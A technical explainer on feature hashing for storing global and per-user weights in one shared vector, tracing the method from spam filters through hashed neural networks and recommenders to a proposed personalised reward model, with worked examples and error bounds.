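Hashed-weight sharing stores the global weights w₀ and every user's correction wᵤ in a single vector of m slots, where m does not grow with the number of users. *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2009) introduced the scheme for spam filters. The filter needed personal weights because users disagree about what counts as spam, and global weights because most users label few emails or none. With one weight per word and tens of millions of words, a separate vector for each user would have taken far too much memory.

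### How the scheme works

A hash function is a fixed rule that turns any string of characters into a number. The results look random, but the same string always gives the same number. The scheme uses two such functions: h turns a string into a slot number between 1 and m, and ξ turns it into a sign, +1 or −1. To score an email for user u, the system takes these steps:

1. It starts with a vector of m zeros. For each word in the email, it adds ξ(word) to the entry in slot h(word).
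2. It attaches the user's identity to each word and repeats the operation with the tagged word, which usually lands in a different slot and may get a different sign.
3. It takes the inner product of the finished vector with the stored vector of m weights.

During training, the system compares this score with the user's label and adjusts the weights in the slots that the email uses. An email with 100 different words uses at most 200 slots, however many users the system has. The system doesn't need a dictionary because it can recompute a word's slot from the word itself.

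To write this as a formula, let x be the vector of word counts. Let H₀(x) be the vector of length m that results from hashing the plain words, and Hᵤ(x) the one that results from hashing the words tagged with user u. Slot i of a hashed vector contains the sum of ξ(j)xⱼ over all words j with h(j) = i. (Weinberger and colleagues write φ for this map, and their printed definition has a slip in the indices that their proofs do not repeat.) Their equation 6 gives the contents of the stored vector wₕ:

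wₕ = H₀(w₀) + Σᵤ Hᵤ(wᵤ).

The score for user u is then

⟨H₀(x) + Hᵤ(x), wₕ⟩ = ⟨x, w₀ + wᵤ⟩ + distortion + interference.

Distortion comes from collisions within the global weights or within the user's own weights, while interference comes from collisions with a different set of weights, mostly those of other users.

### Two users, three words and eight slots

*Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) illustrates tagged words with a user called Barney, who likes emails containing the word "viagra", while most users do not. Training gives the plain word a weight towards spam and Barney's tagged word a weight against it. When Barney receives such an email, the filter adds the two weights, and the email reaches him if his own weight is larger.

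A small example with invented numbers shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose there are three words, eight slots, and a second user called Wilma. A positive score means spam. Three global weights and three for each of the two users make nine, so at least two weights must share a slot.

| Word as hashed | Weight | Slot | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| viagra | 2.0 | 3 | + |
| invoice | 0.5 | 6 | − |
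| meeting | −1.0 | 1 | + |
| barney_viagra | −3.0 | 5 | − |
| barney_invoice | 0.2 | 8 | + |
| barney_meeting | −0.1 | 2 | + |
| wilma_viagra | 0.4 | 7 | − |
| wilma_invoice | −0.6 | 5 | + |
| wilma_meeting | 0.3 | 4 | − |

Equation 6 multiplies each weight by its sign and adds it to its slot. Slot 5 receives 3.0 from Barney and −0.6 from Wilma, so it contains 2.4. The whole vector is (−1.0, −0.1, 2.0, −0.3, 2.4, −0.5, −0.4, 0.2).

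Wilma and Barney each receive an email containing only the word "viagra". For Wilma, the system reads slot 3 with a plus sign and slot 7 with a minus sign, which gives 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, the correct score. For Barney, it reads slot 3 with a plus sign and slot 5 with a minus sign, which gives 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4. Without the collision, his score would have been 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0. His personal weight still overrides the global one, but by less than it should.

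Wilma is worse off when she receives an email with the word "invoice". Her correct score is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the email should narrowly avoid the spam folder. Instead, the system reads 0.5 from slot 6 and 2.4 from slot 5, for a score of 2.9, and marks the email as spam. The same collision causes an error of 0.6 for Barney and 3.0 for Wilma, because the error in each user's score is the size of the other user's weight. Users with strong and unusual tastes therefore cause the largest errors for the users they collide with.

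### Why the signs are random

If one of the two colliding words had the opposite sign, the error in Wilma's score would have been −3.0 instead of 3.0. The two cases are equally likely, so the average error is zero. In general, for any set of hashed words,

⟨H(x), H(w)⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ξ(i) ξ(j) xᵢ wⱼ [h(i) = h(j)],

where the square bracket is 1 if words i and j share a slot and 0 otherwise. The terms with i = j have ξ(i)² = 1 and add up to ⟨x, w⟩, the correct score. In every other term, the product ξ(i)ξ(j) is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the term averages zero. Weinberger and colleagues call the hashed inner product unbiased for this reason.

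An earlier version of the method, by Shi and colleagues, did not use random signs. Without them, each pair of different words adds xᵢwⱼ/m to the average score, because two words share a slot with probability 1/m. Word counts are never negative, so if most weights are positive, collisions raise almost all scores.

The average is over all the hash functions the developers might have picked. A working system keeps one pair of functions, so Wilma's filter would overrate every email about an invoice by 3.0 for as long as the stored weights stay the same. Unbiasedness rules out a systematic error in one direction across users, but a particular user's scores can still be consistently wrong.

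### Training the hashed vector directly

Equation 6 describes the result of fitting all the weights separately and then hashing them. In practice, the system trains the m stored numbers directly and the separate weights never exist, so training may limit the harm from collisions. *Hashing Representations for Machine Learning*, a web page on the method, gives this as the reason a single hash function works so well. Attenberg and colleagues add that training is unlikely to put large weights on slots with an ambiguous meaning.

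Let s be the number in slot 5 in the example, and hold the other slots fixed. Barney's "viagra" emails get through only if 2.0 − s is negative, so s must be above 2.0. Wilma's invoices get through only if 0.5 + s is negative, so s must be below −0.5. No value of s meets both conditions, and training will favour whichever user has labelled more of these emails. Training could also lower the global weight for "invoice" until Wilma's invoices get through, but that would change the scores of every other user's invoices.

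The tagged words of a user who has labelled nothing hash to slots that other people's emails have already filled, so the user does not start from wᵤ = 0 as they would in the unhashed design.

### The experiment at Yahoo

Weinberger and colleagues tested the scheme on 3.2 million emails labelled by 433,167 Yahoo users. The emails contained 40 million different words. They trained with squared loss on the first ten days of a two-week period and tested on the last four. Since losing a legitimate email is worse than seeing some spam, they set each filter's threshold so that it misclassified 1% of legitimate test emails, and measured how much spam got through.

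The personalised filter with 2²² slots (about 4.2 million) let through about 30% less spam on average than the baseline, a global filter with 2²⁶ slots (about 67 million).

The baseline has more slots than there are words, but with random placement about 45% of the words would still share a slot with another word. It is therefore not exactly equivalent to a filter without hashing, although Weinberger and colleagues regard it as such. These collisions can't have done much harm, because the global filter performed about equally well with 2²² slots. Attenberg and colleagues report that it performed only 8% worse even with 2¹⁸ slots, or about 150 words per slot.

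Personalisation adds far more weights. Weinberger and colleagues count 16 trillion possible combinations of a user and a word, almost four million for each of the 2²² slots. Very few of these combinations occur, because the average user in the data had only about seven emails. If each email contained 100 different words, at most 320 million combinations would occur, or about 76 per slot.

The 30% reduction is the gain from personalisation minus the harm from collisions. Weinberger and colleagues could not measure the two separately, because that would have required a personalised filter without hashing. They also agreed not to publish absolute error rates, so the share of spam getting through could have fallen from 10% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.7%. The 30% is also an average, which can obscure large differences between users. These differences depended partly on how many emails each user had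 labelled.

### From emails to comparisons

No published reward model for language models appears to store its users' weights in one hashed vector. Barreto and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues do not hash their users' weights, and neither does the similar design in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024). The following version is therefore derived from the spam filter and has not been tested on preference data.

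The difference vector z takes the place of the email. Its d entries take the place of the word counts, and the number of each entry, with or without the user's identity attached, takes the place of the word. The margin for user u is

Mᵤ = ⟨H₀(z) + Hᵤ(z), wₕ⟩.

If z is the chosen answer's feature vector minus the rejected one's, training minimises the sum of −ln σ(Mᵤ) over all comparisons. Neither equation 6 nor the argument about random signs depends on the loss, so the logistic loss can replace the squared loss. Attenberg and colleagues note that hashing works equally well with many other classifiers.

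Hashing is linear, so hashing the difference between two feature vectors gives the same result as hashing each one and then subtracting. The system can therefore score a single answer, as best-of-N sampling requires, even though it is trained only on pairs of answers.

A training step on one user's choice changes the margin for every user. Suppose all slots contain zero and a user picks the short answer in the running example, where z = (1, 0, 0.8) and ‖z‖² = 1.64. The margin is zero, so the model gives the rejected answer a probability of one half. With a step size of 0.5, training adds 0.25z to the global weights and 0.25z to the user's own. Ignoring collisions, the user's margin on this pair rises to 2 × 0.25 × 1.64 = 0.82, and every other user's rises to 0.41.

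Other users receive half the effect through the global weights, and adding slots does not reduce this. Developers can reduce it by multiplying the tagged copy of z by a constant c before hashing. The user's own margin then moves by 0.41(1 + c²), while everybody else's still moves by 0.41, so with c = 3 other users receive a tenth of the effect. If training penalises the squared length of wₕ, c² corresponds to μ/λ, the ratio between the two penalties in the unhashed design. But scaling by c also multiplies the effect of a collision between two users' personal weights by c², so stronger personalisation requires more slots.

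The Yahoo result may not carry over, because difference vectors are much denser than emails. An email contains perhaps a hundred of the 40 million words, so its score depends on very few slots. In a feature vector from a neural network, almost every entry is nonzero. With d = 2,048, each margin depends on 2,048 global weights and 2,048 personal ones, and every collision among them affects it. Most combinations of user and feature are also used, whereas at Yahoo most were not. With 400,000 users there are 819 million personal weights, an average of 195 for each of 2²² slots.

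### When hashing saves enough to matter

Those 819 million weights take up 3.3 gigabytes at four bytes each, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. Hashing them into 2²² slots would reduce this to 17 megabytes, but few developers would accept interference between users to save three gigabytes. With 32 weights per user, as in the reward-feature model, the total is only 51 megabytes without hashing. Hashing made more sense for the spam filter, because separate weights for every user and word would have taken about 69 terabytes.

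Hashing is therefore useful mainly when the per-user part is much larger than a final layer of weights. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026), each private adapter has 4.19 million parameters, which comes to 6.7 terabytes for 400,000 users. However, parameters inside a network do not enter the score as a simple inner product, so the argument for unbiased scores no longer applies. Random signs still make the average error in each weight zero, but the network can turn these weight errors into a nonzero average error in its scores.

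Other methods can also store users' weights in this little space. Sui and colleagues found that private adapters overlap a good deal. The 32 most important directions from one group of users' adapters, 0.8% of the available dimensions, accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of other users' adapters, compared with 0.78% for random directions. Their system learns a shared set of adapter pieces and fits only eight numbers per user, which take up 13 megabytes for 400,000 users. It scored better than private adapters on all 12 measures across six tasks in personalised classification, rating and writing, though none of the tasks was reward modelling and the comparison comes from the system's developers. The results still show a weakness of hashing, which combines weights at random and so cannot use any similarity between users beyond what the global weights capture.

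Simpler ways to save memory than hashing may be enough. *Ad Click Prediction*, by McMahan, Holt and colleagues, describes how Google predicts clicks on advertisements, another task with an enormous number of features. According to Gradient Flow's *Big Data and Advertising*, the team saved memory by storing each weight in a compact fixed-point format instead of 64 bits, and reported that feature hashing brought no significant benefit.

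### Hashing the weights of a neural network

*Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) later applied the same idea to the weights of a single network. In its HashedNets, connections within a layer share slots, with random signs as in the spam filter. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a HashedNet with 1,000 hidden units, compressed to 1/64 of its size, misread 2.79% of the digits, while an ordinary network with the same number of stored weights misread 6.28%. At 1/8 of full size, however, the ordinary network did better on three of the eight datasets.

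They also fixed the number of slots and varied the number of connections. With eight times as many connections as slots, the error on MNIST fell from 3% to 1.61%. With as many slots as connections, the hashed network did worse than an ordinary one because it had collisions but no extra connections. Hashing users' weights likewise gains nothing when every weight could have its own slot. *A Comparative Study of Neural Network Compression* (2019) notes that nobody had compared HashedNets directly with iterative pruning, which removes unimportant connections in several rounds.

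*Uni-LoRA* (Li, Li et al., 2025) hashes a LoRA adapter for a large language model. It assigns each weight to a random slot, without signs, and divides the number in the slot by the square root of the number of weights that share it. On Gemma-7B, this reduced an adapter of 200 million weights to 520,000 stored numbers, or about 385 weights per slot. The compressed adapter solved 75.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 74.9% for the full adapter. On MATH, which is harder, it solved 28.9%, compared with 31.3% for the full adapter. On Mistral-7B, the compressed adapter also did slightly better than the full one on GSM8K and worse on MATH.

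The Uni-LoRA paper also proves that the distance between two slot vectors equals the distance between the adapters they produce. This does not guarantee that any slot vector produces an adapter close to the desired one, and the loss on MATH may reflect that.

In both methods, all the weights that share a slot belong to one model with one training objective, so training can look for a value that suits that objective overall. The results are little evidence about weights that belong to people who want opposite things. They do suggest the option of hashing each user's adapter into a private vector. At 520,000 numbers per user, 400,000 users would need about 830 gigabytes. Hashing would cause some distortion in every user's adapter, but no interference between users.

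### Hashed user tables in recommender systems

Recommender systems provide the closest evidence on collisions between users. They normally store one vector for each user and each item, but developers often save memory by hashing the IDs to a limited number of rows. Two users who collide then share their entire vector, whereas most users of the spam filter share a few weights with many different people. *Learning to Collide* (2022) points out that two IDs sharing a row may appeal to opposite groups, and proposes learning the hash function from past data to control which IDs collide.

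*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper on ByteDance's recommender, compares hashed tables with tables free of collisions. In a test on MovieLens, a public set of 25 million film ratings, hashing reduced 162,541 user IDs to 149,970 and 59,047 film IDs to 57,361. The model without collisions ranked films more accurately from the first pass through the data onwards. A model in production also did better without collisions. To save memory, the recommender leaves out IDs that occur only a few times, on the grounds that it cannot learn good vectors for them anyway. In a reward model, the same rule would leave most users without personalisation.

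*Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates for much larger tables at Meta. With 150 million user IDs, ordinary hashing had a collision rate of almost 30% in a table of 200 million rows, and still 13.6% with 500 million rows. These rates appear to leave out the first ID in each row. If every ID that shares a row is counted, random hashing into 200 million rows would affect about 53% of users.

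Their remedy records which ID occupies each row and, if the row is taken, tries the next rows until one is free. With 200 million rows and up to 256 attempts, no collisions remained. Zhao and colleagues then used the method in a video-ranking model with about three billion monthly users. Predictions improved on 14 of 17 tasks and stayed about the same on the other three. The gains were small, at 0.38% for predicting whether a user would share a video and about 0.1% for the other tasks they list.

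Collisions between users may matter in a hashed reward model even if they hardly matter in a ranking model of this kind. The ranking model usually has much other information about a user, such as what the person has watched, and can partly make up for a bad user vector, but a hashed reward model has only the personal weights to tell users apart.

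## Distortion, the error within one set of weights

In equation 7 of Weinberger and colleagues, the hashed margin ⟨H₀(z) + Hᵤ(z), wₕ⟩ is the true margin plus distortion and interference. Multiplying out the hashed margin gives a sum of inner products. Two of them, ⟨H₀(z), H₀(w₀)⟩ and ⟨Hᵤ(z), Hᵤ(wᵤ)⟩, should equal ⟨z, w₀⟩ and ⟨z, wᵤ⟩, and distortion is their total error. The other products should be zero, and their sum is interference, which includes collisions between the user's own weights and the global ones.

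Equation 9 defines the size of the distortion as

|⟨H₀(z), H₀(w₀)⟩ − ⟨z, w₀⟩| + |⟨Hᵤ(z), Hᵤ(wᵤ)⟩ − ⟨z, wᵤ⟩|.

This is an upper limit on the error in equation 7 because it uses absolute values, while in equation 7 a positive error in the global part can cancel a negative one in the personal part. In the example with Barney and Wilma, each of the three sets of weights occupied three different slots, so the distortion was zero and all the errors were interference.

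Voting theorists use "distortion" for an unrelated quantity, how much total welfare a voting rule can lose because it uses only voters' rankings of the options and not how strongly they prefer one to another.

### The mean and variance of the error

In the running example, z = (1, 0, 0.8), the weights are w = (0.8, −0.4, 0.5), and the true margin is 1.2. If the first and third features share a slot and have the same sign, the slot contains a weight of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, the hashed z has 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 in that position, and the margin is 2.34. If they have opposite signs, the weight is 0.3, the hashed z has 0.2, and the margin is 0.06. The error is +1.14 in the first case and −1.14 in the second, so it averages zero.

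In general, a collision between features i and j adds or subtracts zᵢwⱼ + zⱼwᵢ. The total error is the sum of these terms over all pairs of features that share a slot, each with the sign ξ(i)ξ(j). To find its variance, square the sum and take the average over the hash functions. A product of terms from two different pairs averages zero, because at least one feature appears in it only once and its random sign is as likely to be +1 as −1. What remains is the square of each term, multiplied by the probability 1/m that the two features share a slot:

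variance = (1/m) Σ (zᵢwⱼ + zⱼwᵢ)², summed over all pairs i < j.

This is Lemma 2 of Weinberger and colleagues in a slightly different form. For the running example the three pairs contribute 0.16, 1.30 and 0.10, so the variance is 1.56/m. Expanding the squares gives

variance = (1/m) (‖z‖²‖w‖² + ⟨z, w⟩² − 2 Σᵢ zᵢ²wᵢ²),

which is never more than 2‖z‖²‖w‖²/m, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The number of features does not appear in this limit.

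Lemma 2 assumes that the weights were fixed before anyone picked the hash functions. When a system trains the slots directly, the weights depend on the hash functions, so the lemma describes the result only approximately. The probabilities also assume that nobody chose the inputs to collide.

### A guarantee from the variance alone

Chebyshev's inequality states that a random quantity differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most its variance divided by t². Set t = ε‖z‖‖w‖, where ε is the error that the developers will tolerate as a fraction of ‖z‖‖w‖. The probability of a larger error is then at most 2/(mε²), which is no more than δ as long as

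m ≥ 2 / (ε²δ).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 2 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 20,000 slots. The same number of slots is enough for the global and personal parts together if √(‖w₀‖² + ‖wᵤ‖²) replaces ‖w‖, because the two parts have independent signs, so their variances add. In *Fully Understanding the Hashing Trick*, Freksen, Kamma and Larsen (2018) apply this argument to the length of a hashed vector and get the same threshold.

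A simple hash function is enough for the guarantee, because the derivation uses the slots of only two features at a time and the signs of at most four. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Freksen, 2021) describes simple functions that meet these requirements, including a third-degree polynomial with random coefficients, modulo a large prime, for the signs.

Whether ε = 0.1 is small enough to preserve a predicted choice depends on the angle between z and w. In the running example, ‖z‖‖w‖ is 1.31, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.13, which is too small to overturn a margin of 1.2. But z and w point in nearly the same direction in that example, which is unlikely with thousands of features. If the margin were only 2% of ‖z‖‖w‖, an error within the guarantee could be five times the margin. Preserving the predicted choice would then require ε = 0.02, and therefore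 500,000 slots.

That is still well below the spam filter's 2²² slots. With that many slots and δ = 0.01, the tolerated error falls to 0.7% of ‖z‖‖w‖. A user with 2,048 weights has about 2.1 million pairs of weights, and each pair has a one in 4.2 million chance of sharing a slot. The expected number of collisions is therefore one half, and about 61% of users have no collisions among their own weights.

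The guarantee requires many more slots when it has to cover many comparisons at once. At δ = 0.01, no more than 1% of comparisons will, on average, have an error above the limit, which is enough for many purposes. The simplest way to guarantee that 1,000 given comparisons all stay within the limit is to divide δ by 1,000, and Chebyshev's inequality then requires 20 million slots. Weinberger and colleagues wanted a bound in which the probability of a large error falls exponentially, so that the number of slots would grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

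### The exponential bound that proved false

The bound they published in 2009 as Theorem 3 concerned how much hashing changes the length of a vector x. It depends on η, the largest absolute value among the entries of x divided by ‖x‖, which is small when no entry dominates. According to the theorem, the probability that hashing changes the squared length by more than a fraction √2σ + ε is at most exp(−√ε/(4η)), where σ is the standard deviation from Lemma 2 for a vector of length 1.

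This depends on the number of slots only through σ. If the theorem were true, reducing η could make the probability of failure arbitrarily small without adding any slots. η is easy to reduce, because copying every entry c times and dividing each copy by √c lowers η by a factor of √c without changing the length.

The 2010 correction, which credits Tamas Sarlos and Ravi Kumar with the write-up of the errors, turns this into a contradiction. Take n + 1 points, each with a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere, so that every two of them are at squared distance 2. Copy each entry 512(ln n)² times and hash the result into 128 slots. The differences between points now have η = 1/(32 ln n). Corollary 5 of the 2009 paper, which extends Theorem 3 to all pairs of points, gives a relative error of at most

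√(2/128) + 64η²(ln n)² = 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16

with probability at least one half. The logarithms cancel, so 128 slots would be enough for any number of points. But the mathematician Noga Alon had already proved that any map which keeps all these distances to within a quarter needs a number of dimensions that grows with log n.

A packing argument shows why the number of points must be limited. If every squared distance stays between 1.5 and 2.5, the points are at least 1.22 apart, so balls of radius 0.61 around them don't overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius 2.2 centred on any one of the points. In 128 dimensions, the large ball has less than 10⁷¹ times the volume of a small one, so there can't be more than 10⁷¹ points. The false corollary allowed any number of points.

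The proof contained an elementary mistake. It compared two hash functions and let t be the number of features they place in different slots. It then assumed that a certain sum was at most 2t, but the sum always equals twice the total number of features, and the rest of the argument depended on t. The proof also contained an algebraic slip, but correcting it gives a failure probability of exp(−ε/(12η)), which still contradicts Alon's result. *Hashing Representations for Machine Learning* now lists the theorem as originally wrong but since fixed.

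### The corrected theorem and a reward model

The corrected Theorem 3 has two conditions:

m ≥ 72 ln(1/δ) / ε² and η ≤ ε / (18 √(ln(1/δ) ln(m/δ))).

If both hold, hashing changes the squared length by a fraction ε or more with probability at most 2δ. The new proof first shows that when all entries are small, no slot is likely to receive much more than its share of the vector's squared length. It then shows that when the squared length is spread this evenly, the random signs nearly cancel. The condition on η is there because a single large entry would overload its slot.

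A bound on lengths also gives a bound on margins. For any two vectors a and b,

4⟨a, b⟩ = ‖a + b‖² − ‖a − b‖².

Let a and b be z and w scaled to length 1. If hashing preserves the squared lengths of a + b and a − b to within a fraction ε, the error in ⟨a, b⟩ is at most ε. The condition on η therefore has to hold for both a + b and a − b.

For a reward model with 2,048 features, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and 2²² slots, the first condition requires about 33,000 slots and is easily met. For the second, ln(1/δ) is 4.61 and ln(m/δ) is 19.85. The square root of their product is 9.56, so η can be at most 0.1 / (18 × 9.56), or about 0.0006. The smallest η possible for a vector with 2,048 entries is 1/√2,048 = 0.022, which requires all entries to have the same absolute value. This is 38 times the limit. With these settings, the corrected theorem applies only to vectors with at least three million nonzero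 entries.

Accepting a larger error does not help either, because at this δ and m, ε would have to be 3.8, and the theorem requires it to be less than 1. Adding slots slightly lowers the limit on η, because m appears in its denominator. This must be an artefact of the proof, since extra slots reduce the variance.

The exponential bound therefore gives no guarantee for this reward model, but the cruder Chebyshev's inequality gives one with 20,000 slots. Even for vectors that meet the condition on η, Chebyshev's inequality requires fewer slots than the exponential bound unless δ is below about 0.005.

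### The exact trade-off

Later work confirmed that the corrected theorem was too cautious, so its failure does not mean that hashing distorts these vectors badly. In the corrected theorem, the largest permitted η is proportional to ε. Dasgupta, Kumar and Sarlós (2010) improved this to √ε, apart from logarithmic factors, which permits a larger η when ε is small. Dahlgaard, Knudsen and Thorup (2017), in *Practical Hash Functions for Similarity Estimation and Dimensionality Reduction*, reduced the logarithmic factors and showed that their bound still holds, up to a small extra term, with mixed tabulation, a hash function fast enough for practical use. The earlier proofs had assumed truly random functions.

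Freksen and colleagues then settled the question up to constant factors. Let ν be the largest value such that hashing preserves the squared length of every vector with η ≤ ν to within a fraction ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Write L for the base-2 logarithm of 1/δ. There are three cases:

- If m ≥ 2/(ε²δ), then ν = 1, so the guarantee covers every vector.
- If m is below a constant times L/ε², then ν = 0, so no condition on the largest entry is enough.
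- In between, ν is a constant times √ε × min{ log₂(εm/L) / L, √(log₂(ε²m/L) / L) }.

The 2/(ε²δ) threshold comes from Chebyshev's inequality, and it is tight, as a vector with 2/ε equal entries shows. For ε = 0.1, the vector has 20 entries, and one collision changes its squared length by exactly the fraction ε. The entries form 190 pairs, so with 20,000 slots the expected number of collisions is 190/20,000, and the probability of failure is about 0.95%. Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 1%, only slightly above the actual probability for this vector.

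A vector with many small entries may need far fewer slots. The number depends on the constant in the middle case. Freksen and colleagues could prove only that this constant is at least 1/64, so they measured it by hashing about 17 million vectors of zeros and ones for each combination of settings. The measured constant was at least 0.725, except for vectors with seven or fewer nonzero entries.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and 4,096 slots, the measured constant gives ν of about 0.14. The even 2,048-entry vector, at 0.022, is well inside this limit, and its largest entry could be six times as large without crossing it. With the proven constant, ν would be 0.003 and the vector would fail again. The case for fewer than 20,000 slots therefore rests on experiments with vectors whose nonzero entries were all equal. Relying on those experiments seems reasonable, since equal entries are the hard case in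 theory.

The number of dimensions can't be reduced much further. According to Freksen, any random linear map with this guarantee needs at least about 4 ln(1/δ)/ε² dimensions when ε and δ are small, which is roughly 1,800 here.

### Hashing each feature several times

If a few features dominate, developers can reduce η with the copying trick from the refutation. They hash each feature under c different names and divide each copy by √c. Copying does not make the false theorem true, but it helps a vector meet the conditions of a correct one. Meeting the corrected Theorem 3 would take nearly 1,450 copies of each feature in the even 2,048-entry vector. The exact trade-off requires far fewer, about 12 for a vector with η = 0.5, given 4,096 slots and the measured constant.

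Copying makes large errors rarer but small errors more frequent. Without copies, the two entries of a vector with equal entries and length 1 collide with probability 1/m, and a collision changes the squared length from 1 to 2 or 0. With four copies, there are eight entries and 28 pairs, so a collision is 28 times as likely, but one collision changes the squared length by only 0.25. An error of 0.5 or more requires at least two collisions.

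The variance rises from 1/m to 1.75/m in this example. Lemma 6 of Weinberger and colleagues gives the general increase for lengths, although its last term as printed lacks a division by m. For a margin, Lemma 2 gives

variance with c copies = (1/m) (‖z‖²‖w‖² + ⟨z, w⟩² − (2/c) Σᵢ zᵢ²wᵢ²).

In the running example, four copies raise the variance from 1.56/m to 2.76/m, and no number of copies can raise it above 3.16/m. If z and w both have 2,048 entries of equal size, the increase is less than 0.1%. The variance never exceeds the limit used in the Chebyshev argument, so 20,000 slots are still enough for any number of copies.

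The extra variance arises because copies of the same feature can collide with each other. Daniel Kane and Jelani Nelson avoided this with the sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, which puts the copies of each feature in s different slots and gives each copy its own random sign. Repeating the derivation of Lemma 2 for this construction gives exactly the variance of hashing once. In *Understanding Sparse JL for Feature Hashing*, Jagadeesan (2019) worked out the tight trade-off for every s and found that the permitted η grows roughly as √s. On real datasets, s = 4, 8 and 16 all preserved lengths better than s = 1, and 8 and 16 produced up to ten times fewer failures. Computing each margin takes longer, however, because it involves s times as many slots.

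Instead of reading more slots, developers can spread the vector's magnitude more evenly across its entries. Freksen describes a randomised Walsh–Hadamard transform, which flips the signs of the entries at random and then mixes them all with a fixed orthogonal matrix. Applying it to both z and w leaves every margin unchanged, and for 2,048 features it usually brings η below 0.1. The transform adds only a little computation for a reward model, whose feature vectors are already dense. It would be a poor choice for emails, because it would turn a hundred nonzero entries into millions.

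A reward model with a fixed list of features can also avoid distortion entirely. Developers could give the global weights 2,048 slots of their own, hash only the user's identity to get a starting slot, and store that user's weights in a block of consecutive slots from there. No two weights from the same set would then collide. A spam filter cannot do this, because its list of words has no fixed length. Storing weights in blocks does increase the worst-case interference between users. Two users whose blocks overlap would collide on as many as 2,048 weights, whereas two users have one collision on average with ordinary hashing into 2²² slots.

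## Interference, the error from other users' weights

Every set of weights is in the same m slots, so the system reads some of other people's weights whenever it scores an answer for one user. Equation 8 of Weinberger and colleagues writes the resulting error as two sums. For user u and difference vector z,

interference = Σ ⟨H₀(z), Hᵥ(wᵥ)⟩ over all v ≠ 0, plus Σ ⟨Hᵤ(z), Hᵥ(wᵥ)⟩ over all v ≠ u,

where v runs over the sets of weights and v = 0 is the global set.

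The first sum multiplies the global copy of the input by everyone's personal weights, including the user's own. The second multiplies the user's personal copy by the global weights and everyone else's personal weights. The collision between Barney and Wilma in slot 5 belongs to the second sum. If Wilma's weight for "invoice" had landed in slot 3, which holds the global weight for "viagra", the collision would have belonged to the first sum and lowered the score of every email containing "viagra" by 0.6, whoever received it. The first sum doesn't depend on u, so for a given pair of answers it adds the same error to every user's margin, while the error from the second sum differs from user to user.

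Machine-learning researchers also use "interference" for two other problems. One is conflicting gradients, where two users' comparisons push a shared parameter in opposite directions. This happens in the global weights regardless of the number of slots, but only if the users disagree. The error in equation 8 arises even between users with identical tastes, because the effect of a collision depends on random slots and signs. When training adjusts the slots directly, a collision can cause both problems, because the slot becomes a shared parameter that users who disagree can push in opposite directions, as Barney and Wilma did.

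The other problem is forgetting, where later training overwrites what earlier training learned. Forgetting depends on the order of the data, while equation 8 gives the same error for the same weights whichever user came first. Both errors are smaller when different tasks use nearly orthogonal vectors. *Continual learning using hash-routed convolutional neural networks* (2020) covers networks that learn tasks in sequence, and builds on the fact that vectors hashed with different functions have an inner product of about zero on average.

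### Theorem 7 and its proof

Let W be the vector of m numbers that the other sets of weights leave in the slots, and let ‖·‖∞ denote the largest absolute value among a vector's entries. Theorem 7 of Weinberger and colleagues states that the probability of |⟨Hᵤ(z), W⟩| exceeding ε is at most

2 exp( −(ε²/2) / (‖W‖²‖z‖²/m + ε‖W‖∞‖z‖∞/3) ).

The first step in the proof is to write the inner product as a sum of terms Xⱼ = zⱼ ξ(j) W_h(j), one for each feature j, where h(j) and ξ(j) are the slot and sign of feature j tagged with user u.

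1. The sign ξ(j) is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever number is in the slot. Each Xⱼ therefore averages zero, and so does the sum.
2. Squaring Xⱼ removes the sign. Since every slot is equally likely, the squared content of the slot averages ‖W‖²/m, and Xⱼ² averages zⱼ²‖W‖²/m. Adding up the features gives a variance of ‖z‖²‖W‖²/m.
3. No term is larger than C = ‖z‖∞‖W‖∞ in absolute value. Bernstein's inequality says that a sum of independent terms with mean zero, variance V in total and no term above C exceeds t with probability at most exp(−(t²/2) / (V + Ct/3)). Substituting V and C, and doubling the result to cover errors in both directions, gives the theorem.

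The mistake in the original Theorem 3 doesn't affect this proof. Theorem 7 also has no condition like the one on η that made the corrected Theorem 3 useless for a reward model. A dominant entry in z only weakens the bound, through the second term of the denominator.

### How interference grows with the number of users

Weinberger and colleagues apply the theorem once to each sum in equation 8 to argue that interference is small. They "do not derive the exact bounds" for lack of space, so the theorem does not establish how large ‖W‖ becomes with many users.

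The squared content of a slot is the sum of the squared weights in it plus cross products between different weights. The cross products have random signs and average zero. On average, therefore,

‖W‖² = Σ ‖wᵥ‖².

This holds even if all users want the same thing, because the signs stop identical weights from adding up. If N users each have weights of length B, ‖W‖² is about NB². For a difference vector of length 1, the typical interference, meaning its standard deviation, is then

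B √(N/m) for each copy of the input.

The signs of the two copies are independent, so their variances add, and the total is √2 times as large. (The global weights also contribute to the second sum, but they are one set among hundreds of thousands.)

For the 433,167 users in the Yahoo experiment, with B = 1 and 2²² slots, N/m is 0.103. The typical interference is 0.32 for one copy and 0.45 for both.

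Suppose a user's true margin is 0.2. The predicted choice changes if interference is below −0.2, which is 0.44 standard deviations below its mean. Interference is a sum of thousands of small terms with random signs, so its distribution is close to normal and the probability of this is about 0.33. The table repeats the calculation for the five table sizes that Attenberg and colleagues tested on the Yahoo data.

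| Slots | Typical interference, both copies | Sign changes, true margin 0.2 | Sign changes, true margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁸ | 1.82 | 46% | 39% |
| 2²⁰ | 0.91 | 41% | 29% |
| 2²² | 0.45 | 33% | 14% |
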